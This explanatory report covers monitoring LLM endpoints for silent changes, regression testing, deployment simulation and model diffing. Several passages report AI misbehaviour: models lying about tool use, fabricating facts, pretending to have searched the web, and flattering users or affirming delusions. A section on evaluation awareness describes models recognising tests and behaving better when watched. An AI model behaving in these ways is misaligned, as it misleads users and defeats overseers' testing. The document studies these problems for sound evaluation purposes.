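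In laboratory tests on nine open-weight models, the method scored 0.90 for accuracy, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. On 131 commercial endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input for 73% to 78%, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for the model's reasoning. That share is over three times the share of endpoints that return log probabilities, although the two surveys chose their endpoints differently.

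The team also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. The public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, independently confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who relied on the model name without reading the log would not have known.

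Eight changes in that time correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. This doesn't show that changes became more common, because the newer study favoured cheap endpoints and used a different threshold.

### Behavioural fingerprints

Border inputs have to be found separately for each model, and a change can make them useless. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the same prompts for every endpoint. They collect 800 replies of a few tokens each and convert each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, the vectors form the endpoint's fingerprint.

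To compare an old fingerprint with a new one, they calculate the energy distance for each prompt and add up the results:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between old and new replies) − (average distance among old replies) − (average distance among new replies)

Suppose we compare replies only by length, and the old replies are equally likely to have 10 or 12 words. Two random old replies differ by 1 word on average. If the new replies have the same lengths, the distance is 2 × 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. If they have 14 or 16 words instead, old and new replies differ by 4 words on average, and the distance is 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. Shuffling replies between the old and new groups shows how large a distance chance would produce.

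Testing a model every hour at the 5% significance level would give about one false alarm a day even if the model never changed. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over successive fingerprints and report a change only when the total passes a threshold.

In a test on a self-hosted model, the system detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and quantization at the next hourly fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

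They then monitored Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosts. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra differed enough to count as a change. A provider that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware might produce that pattern without updating anything. In December, the system reported a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it was not evidence that Parasail's customers had received worse answers.

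Most of the team works at Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring service, and the validation covers only a few examples of each kind of change. The method also needs 800 requests per check, compared with 15 for border inputs. For the shop, either method works best as an alarm. When it goes off, the shop can rerun its own test questions to see whether the change matters.

### Changes in disposition

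The shop can't tell from an alarm based on first words whether its assistant has become more willing to flatter customers or follow harmful requests. Kaplan calls such stable tendencies a model's disposition, and a change in them disposition drift. Measuring this drift takes more work because someone has to choose revealing questions and grade the answers.

One large apparent case of an unannounced change comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second model played the user in 20-turn conversations. A grader counted negative behaviour, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

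Researchers tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from an earlier project, SpiralBench. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts, the same model name and GPT-5 as the grader. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations and no repeated runs in either month. But GPT-4o behaved roughly the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version had stayed the same, but the name they used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", is an alias, so OpenAI had most likely pointed it at a newer model. Either way, people who had relied on the August results could no longer count on them.

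They also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers that API model for testing how ChatGPT behaves. Someone who monitors only the API could therefore miss a change in the app.

Kaplan's work addresses a different weakness. Studies of disposition rarely state how small a change they could have detected. He created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. He then asked the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would take more resources or power than their task required.

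For the test to detect drift in Qwen3.5-9B 80% of the time, the drift had to be at least about 3 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning switched off, because the answers then varied more. Halving these minimums would take four times as many questions.

The results for Qwen are a warning to anyone who tests a model in only one setting. The table shows the fall in the share of acceptable answers, compared with a model that had trained only on correct advice:

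| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on (points) | Fall with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

A test with reasoning on found nothing when the harmful share was 75%, although the same weights behaved far worse with reasoning off. Readings of the model's activations also moved steadily as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text still seemed to hide about half as much of the drift as real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

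A shop that turned off a model's reasoning to save money could expose a fault that its tests had missed. It is unknown whether this happens with commercial updates, because Kaplan studied two small models that he had deliberately altered.

### The claim that 91% of models drift within 90 days

Many web pages about monitoring claim that 91% of language models in commercial use drift within 90 days of deployment. tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade Trap* cites no source for the figure, and *The Six-Month Cliff* (2026), on the same site, attributes it to "industry data". Verma's *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently* credits InsightFinder, a company that sells monitoring software, and warns that nobody has independently verified the company's method. Delos Intelligence's *AI Model Drift* (2026) applies the 91% to "enterprise" models over 12 months and credits a different company, Evidently AI.

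The number almost certainly comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They applied each of four conventional methods (a linear regression, two methods based on decision trees and a simple neural network) to 32 sets of dated records, and tested no language models. The models predicted the next day's weather in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics and 15 airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks.

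In each trial, the researchers trained a model on a year of records and then tested it on later ones, without retraining. They measured

relative error = squared error on later data / squared error at the time of training

A model whose squared error rose from 4 to 6 would have a relative error of 1.5. The researchers ran thousands of trials with random starting dates and gaps, and found that quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of method and data. Some models stayed accurate for years, while one neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail on data that a linear regression continued to handle.

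How this result became the popular claim is fairly clear, although no page documents every step. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* turned a result about 128 combinations into a headline about machine-learning models in general. In April 2026, Pan's *The AI Feature Lifecycle Decay Problem* correctly cited the 91% as a finding from 32 datasets, then described a 90-day pattern of decline in language models. Other pages on the same website applied the 91% to language models directly.

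The two claims also describe different things. The models in the 2022 study were frozen, so their behaviour did not drift. They became less accurate because the patterns they had learned no longer fitted the newer data.

The log-probability study is a better comparison because it followed each endpoint for an average of 83 days. In that time, 29 of the 189 endpoints (15%) had at least one suspected change. The true share may be higher, because the threshold excluded small changes and most endpoints on the market don't return log probabilities, but the study doesn't support a figure close to 91%.

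## Testing a new version before release

The online shop's 1,000 test questions are a regression suite, a set of cases that a team reruns after every change to check that nothing has broken. Programmers have long relied on such suites, but their usual way of writing them doesn't suit language models.

### Why exact-match tests fail

Tests of ordinary software check for an exact output. A basket of €40 with €5 delivery must come to €45, and any other total is a fault. Suppose the shop tests the question about worn shoes the same way, requiring the answer "No, we only accept unworn shoes". A new model that replies "Sorry, shoes have to be unworn to go back" would fail, although it gives the customer the same information. The old model would also fail on some runs, because its wording is partly random.

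The shop therefore has to test properties of the answer, such as whether it says that worn shoes can't be returned, whether it promises a refund, and whether it fits in the chat window. A few lines of code can measure the length, but a person or a grading model has to judge the meaning.

A single failed case also means less than it does in ordinary software, as Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued early on. They asked five GPT-3.5 models to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two datasets, one with 1,000 general comments and one with 174 discussions among programmers on GitHub. Treating every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible upgrade gave 80 combinations of upgrade, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and about 11% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when an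 upgrade raised accuracy, it almost always made at least one correct prediction wrong.

The 58.8% is a rough figure because the upgrades overlap, so one weak model counts several times. Accuracy is also a poor measure for the general comments, because 959 of the 1,000 were non-toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models scored with any prompt. Ma and colleagues report similar results with a score that accounts for this imbalance.

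They also found that the best prompt changed with the model, which is more useful for designing a test suite. On the general comments, a detailed prompt scored 93.8% with text-davinci-003 but only 73.3% with a later model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A short prompt with two examples scored 82.0% with the later model. OpenAI was about to retire the older model, so its customers had to switch. A company that tests a new model only with its current prompt could reject an upgrade that would work well with a different prompt. It should therefore keep its old prompts and record which prompt and model produced each result.

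Repeating a test doesn't make most regressions go away. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times, and in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same label every time. The regressions also clustered. In the GitHub data, 90% of them involved toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the discussions. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend grouping similar cases and failing the new version when a group's score drops by more than a set amount.

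### Whether the gain is more than chance

In the shop's example, the new version answered 840 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the old one 800. The shop can use McNemar's test to check whether this could be chance. The test ignores the questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, since they don't show which version is better. That leaves 90 positive flips and 50 negative ones. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts, divided by its standard error, is

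z = (positive flips − negative flips) / √(positive flips + negative flips) = (90 − 50) / √140 ≈ 3.4

Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tests, so the average improvement is almost certainly real. If the shop had asked each version a different set of 1,000 questions and got the same two scores, the difference would have been only 2.3 standard errors, because one set might have been easier. Using the same questions for both versions makes the test more sensitive without adding any questions.

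The new version is clearly better on average, but it gets 50 questions wrong that the old version got right. Adding more questions to the suite would make the shop more certain of the average gain, but it wouldn't fix those 50 answers. The shop should run both versions several more times on those questions, discard the ones where the result changed by chance, and read the remaining answers to see how serious the errors are, because five false promises of a refund matter more than fifty clumsy answers about shoe care.

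### Limits for each category

Here is one way in which the shop's flips might divide between subjects:

| Subject | Questions | Positive flips | Negative flips | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 600 | 60 | 12 | +8 |
| Products | 300 | 24 | 14 | +3 |
| Refunds | 100 | 6 | 24 | −18 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 50 | +4 |

The new version is much worse on refund questions, by 3.3 standard errors, but the overall score hides the loss because there are six times as many questions about deliveries. A rule that accuracy must not fall by more than five points on any subject would stop this upgrade, but a rule about the overall score would not.

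Chishti and colleagues build a procedure around such limits. It has three parts:

- a production contract, which states measurable rules that the model's answers must meet;
- a regression suite divided by risk, so that the team scores each kind of danger separately;
- a compatibility gate, which compares each score with the contract and holds back the new version for review if any score is too low.

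One example is an assistant that writes code. At least 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its JSON (a strict format for passing data between programs) must be valid, and none of its code may break the security rules. If a version fails, the team can revise the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test it again.

A limit of zero failures is hard to verify. If the shop asks 60 refund questions and sees no forbidden promise, it can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. Testing many categories causes the opposite problem, false alarms. With 20 independent categories, each tested at the 5% significance level, an unchanged model would fail at least one 64% of the time. The shop should therefore keep the number of categories small and put most of its questions into the ones where a mistake would be expensive.

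Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 programming prompts three to five times. Database and login functions mostly stayed stable between versions, but tasks with a fixed output format did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either mistake would stop a program that needs the specified format.

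One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the service, but with so few runs, chance is at least as plausible. They call the trial exploratory and say they chose their limits by intuition. The trial shows that a small team can follow the procedure, but not how many regressions the procedure would catch. They also leave open how a team can know that its test suite covers the cases that matter.

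### Replaying real conversations

A regression suite contains only the cases that someone thought to include. A provider can also draw on the conversations that people had with its previous model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced a method based on this in June, to complement targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation in five steps:

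1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
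5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and messages with attached files.

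The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before and cover only some of the 20 categories. When both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

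Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer on that topic in the test, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 13 cases, the two methods disagreed five times, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally accurate, all five disagreements would favor the same one about 6% of the time (McNemar's test), so the simulation's advantage is likely but not certain.

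The simulation also predicts actual rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of model and behaviour was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, though, so even a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would get a high correlation.

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

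| Behaviour | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was a success, since the old rate gave no sign of the increase. The forecasts for the last two behaviours were worse than no forecast. Calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted.

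### Where the forecasts went wrong

Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming each rate would stay the same as with the previous model (p = 0.66), although the simulation was closer for 11 of them. The scoring gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation's success on lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining shortfall.

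The simulation is most useful when a category's rate changes substantially. It was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

Also, some of the forecasts were made after release. OpenAI registered a set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, before the team had looked at the real rates. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts. The final forecasts beat the difficult prompts on predicted rates (p = 0.047), but only after corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation.

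To find the source of the forecast errors, researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The questions were then the same as the real ones, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The suspected cause is that OpenAI generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service. OpenAI says it has since removed this difference.

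Changes in what people ask caused smaller errors. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

Tools are harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be reckless. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code files, past tool responses and a read-only network connection, a judging model mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would score. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect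 flaws that this one missed.

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The 92% figure came from ordinary chat, so it doesn't measure how reliable this comparison is.

Like any test on a sample, a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

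Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues replaced the last reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

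### Simulated customers at a bank

Replaying a conversation tests only the next reply, because the customer isn't there to respond to it. A business can instead have a model play the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for the AI agents that help customers in Brazil with their payment cards.

The simulator, Snowglobe, generates customers with different problems and ways of writing. Each one talks with the candidate agent and reacts to what it says. When the agent tries to look up an address or order a new card, the simulator intercepts the request and returns a made-up result. A grading model then compares the candidate's conversations with those of the current agent, and only candidates that meet a standard set in advance go on to a trial with real customers.

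To check the simulator, the team compared four versions of an agent that Nubank had already used, with 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each version. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions, since unrelated scores would reach a correlation that high about 13% of the time. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a strong model to act as a customer, ranked the best version last.

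The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. An agent that handles wordy customers well might still fail with someone who types only "card??".

The screen was still useful. In simulated conversations, the starting version of a new Nubank agent transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily 22% of the time. Nubank tried four revisions. Three raised the rate to between 29% and 34%, and the fourth cut it to 16%. In a trial with real customers, the share who solved their problem without asking for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the one it replaced. Its satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics, was 36.69 points higher.

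The new agent also handled a wider range of requests than the old one, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the simulation. In a closer comparison, Nubank next ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of open-weight models and chose a version of Qwen3.5. In simulation, this version failed to look up information correctly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the current model, so the team revised the prompt to reduce these failures. With real customers, Qwen3.5 raised the self-service rate by another 8.82 points, and satisfaction did not clearly change.

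Both trials involved candidates that had passed the screen, so the trials don't show how many good candidates the screen rejected. Alcobaça and colleagues also report that each new version took 4.4 days instead of 21.2, but the two figures come from different agents, and some of the team work for the company that makes Snowglobe. The simulation also doesn't test the bank's own systems, so an agent could pass every simulated conversation and then fail because the real card service is slow.

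### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. It may not do so if it can tell the two apart, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes for real and in 0.1% of those that it takes for tests. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests:

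rate in tests = 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.19%

rate in real use = 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%

The test underestimates the real rate by a factor of five. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about which kind each one was. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 50% for guessing. Among OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, the newest one always scored highest, so the problem seems to be growing.

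Many tests are easy for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly mentioned obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployments, which use real messages, came much closer to real conversations, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on this and two other measures of test awareness.

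Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. This complicates such comparisons, because the measured rate of awareness depends partly on which model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about it unprompted. Some models write remarks such as "this may be a test" in their reasoning. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported such remarks in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment evaluation. GPT-5.2 made them in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found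 them extremely rarely in its own tests. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing it down.

It is less clear how much models' behaviour changes when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, with open-weight reasoning models, the same kind of change had at most small effects on their answers.

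A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and this worry is greatest when a developer has trained the model to behave better. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert behaviour reduced it in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. A developer can make this less likely by testing with real conversations, but can't rule it out by looking only at what the model writes.

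### Searching for differences nobody predicted

OpenAI's release tests for the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so they could not reveal that the model had become more sycophantic. With model diffing, researchers try to solve this problem by searching for differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for.

One approach compares the models' activations, the intermediate numbers they compute. A tool called a crosscoder works in four steps:

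1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations.
2. Train a dictionary of features, which are recurring patterns in those numbers, so that a small selection of features can reproduce both models' activations. Each feature has one vector for model A and one for model B.
3. Compare the lengths of the two vectors:

   share belonging to A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

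A feature with lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 has a share of 0.9, so it belongs mainly to model A. A share of 0.5 means the models have it equally. Testers then read the passages where an unusual feature is active, and strengthen or weaken it inside the model to see how the answers change.

A standard crosscoder tends to overlook differences between two models because its training favours features that help reproduce both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model. In an artificial test where the true differences were known, this found more of them but usually also more false ones.

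The researchers then compared open-weight models from different companies. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature they had not known about that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the refusals stopped, though the model mostly invented the requested text. They also found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier research had led them to expect such political features.

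Most of the features that seemed unique to one model did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour, so people have to sort through them. The results also varied with the random starting point of training. The feature for agreement with the Party appeared in all three runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o before release, but they didn't test this. In early trials, their method had trouble comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is closer to what happens in many updates. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses that case with a tool that found the trained-in behaviour in all ten test models, while an earlier kind of crosscoder found it in six. Each test model had been fine-tuned narrowly, but a commercial update can change many things at once.

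Crosscoders need access to the weights, which the shop doesn't have for a hosted model, but it can compare the text of the answers. In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts.

In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group in one sentence, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the other method, a separate open-weight model reads all the replies, and a tool similar to a crosscoder finds the features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. A grading model then checks each claimed difference on 500 new prompts.

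The two methods were about equally good at finding differences that held up on new prompts, but the simpler one usually produced more general descriptions. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method found that the newer preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the other method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables and found that the share of answers containing one had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. They found no earlier documentation of the change. A shop whose chat window can't display tables would want to know about it before upgrading.

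They also tested both methods on models with known faults. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected this, although the harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs. Only the simpler method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Another model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and neither method detected this. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those it rarely showed.

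The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the method. The shop would probably learn most by comparing the two versions on its own customers' past questions, including the rare and awkward ones. It could then add a regression test for each difference that would cause trouble.

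## Training and combining models so that updates stay compatible

Developers can try to prevent regressions by training the new model to keep the old one's correct answers, or by combining the two models. Most of these methods need access to the weights or the training process, so a customer of a closed model can use only a few of them.

### How a more accurate adviser can make people do worse

In ordinary software, an update is backward compatible if programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, carried the idea over to learned models with this score:

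compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

For the online shop's upgrade, the score is 750 / 800, or about 94%. Accuracy doesn't determine the score, since another version with 840 right answers could score anywhere from 80% to 100%. An exact copy of the old model would score 100% without improving anything.

Compatibility matters because people learn when to trust a system. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor has found that a 95% accurate program is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor trusts it for the patients it is least reliable for.

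To test this, the researchers hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective and was right 80% of the time. Players who accepted its advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could also have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0), so to make money players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects unaided.

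Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors, for instance if Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than players whose Marvin never changed.

The payments help explain why. Suppose the old Marvin fails on blue squares, which are 20% of objects, and the new one fails only on red circles, which are 15%. A player who still distrusts only blue squares accepts the advice on the other 80% of objects, gaining 4 cents when it is right and losing 16 when it is wrong. After the update, that player earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round on average, down from 3.2 cents. If the new errors had all been on blue squares, the same player would still earn 3.2 cents.

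Players adapted after a while, so one incompatible update does temporary harm, but frequent updates could keep users relearning. The game penalized mistakes four times as much as it rewarded correct advice. Where mistakes are less harmful, a more accurate adviser could be better from the start, even if the update is incompatible.

Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 cases and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The models trained on 5,000 cases were better overall, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 40% to 76%.

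### Protecting correct answers during training

Their remedy was to add a second penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

The number λ sets how much compatibility matters. In their tests, some compatibility cost little accuracy, but a high level could cost a lot.

Yan and colleagues tried the same weighting on image-recognition networks, and it reduced negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7% of all cases. Their own method, positive-congruent training, also makes the new model imitate the old model's scores:

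new loss = ordinary loss + (α + β × c) × ½ Σ (new score − old score)²

The sum runs over the possible categories, and c is 1 if the old model classified the picture correctly and 0 if it didn't. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation counts six times as much on pictures the old model got right. Equal weights would also encourage the new model to copy old mistakes. Here are results for retraining one network design from a different random start:

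| α | β | New model's error rate | Negative flips, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no imitation) | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| 0 | 1 (only cases the old model got right) | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0 (all cases equally) | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.6% | 6.9% |

Training a new model to imitate the old one only on examples the old one got right worked poorly. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples. Giving too much weight to the examples the old model got right also made results worse.

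On a collection of wildlife pictures, fine-tuning both versions from the same pre-trained weights still caused negative flips in 7.8% of cases, which the method cut to 2.7%. When the new model had to learn extra categories, the method only reduced flips from 8.1% to 7.1%.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that appear when an update adds new categories to a classifier. A classifier's margin is the correct category's score minus the highest other score. New categories tend to shrink the margins of old ones, so a small shift in scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

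The method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of new categories during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose "sandal" is a new category with a bonus of 2, and a picture of a shoe scores 5 for "shoe" and 4 for "sandal". During training, the sandal score counts as 6, so the software treats the picture as misclassified and increases the shoe score relative to the sandal score. The shoe score keeps that extra lead after the bonus is removed.

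The bonus also makes sandals too easy during training, so the model learns them less well. To correct this, the researchers train it to imitate the old model where the old model was right, and a second, conventionally trained new model where that second model was right. This requires training two new models instead of one.

On CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures, negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3% of pictures in the old categories, and on the larger ImageNet collection from 9.2% to 6.1%. One variant achieved this with a slightly lower error rate across all categories than ordinary training.

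### Combining weights after training

Developers can also mix two finished models. Weight interpolation calculates each weight as

mixed weight = (1 − t) × old weight + t × new weight

With t = 0.75, a weight that is 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one becomes 0.5 in the combined model. A developer can try several values of t without retraining. The two models need the same arrangement of weights, and they should normally share a starting point, because separately trained networks can use the same position for different purposes.

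*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) applies weight interpolation to updates that change the training data. Irankhah and Arif say it aims to reduce negative flips while keeping the new model's gains. The paper also averaged the weights of several new models. This reduced flips as much as averaging the models' predictions did, but running the averaged model took no more compute than running a single model.

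MUSCLE, a 2024 method from Echterhoff and colleagues that Sheng and Lu cite, trains a compatibility adapter between two language-model versions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, so training one usually takes much less compute than training a whole model.

### Combining answers in use

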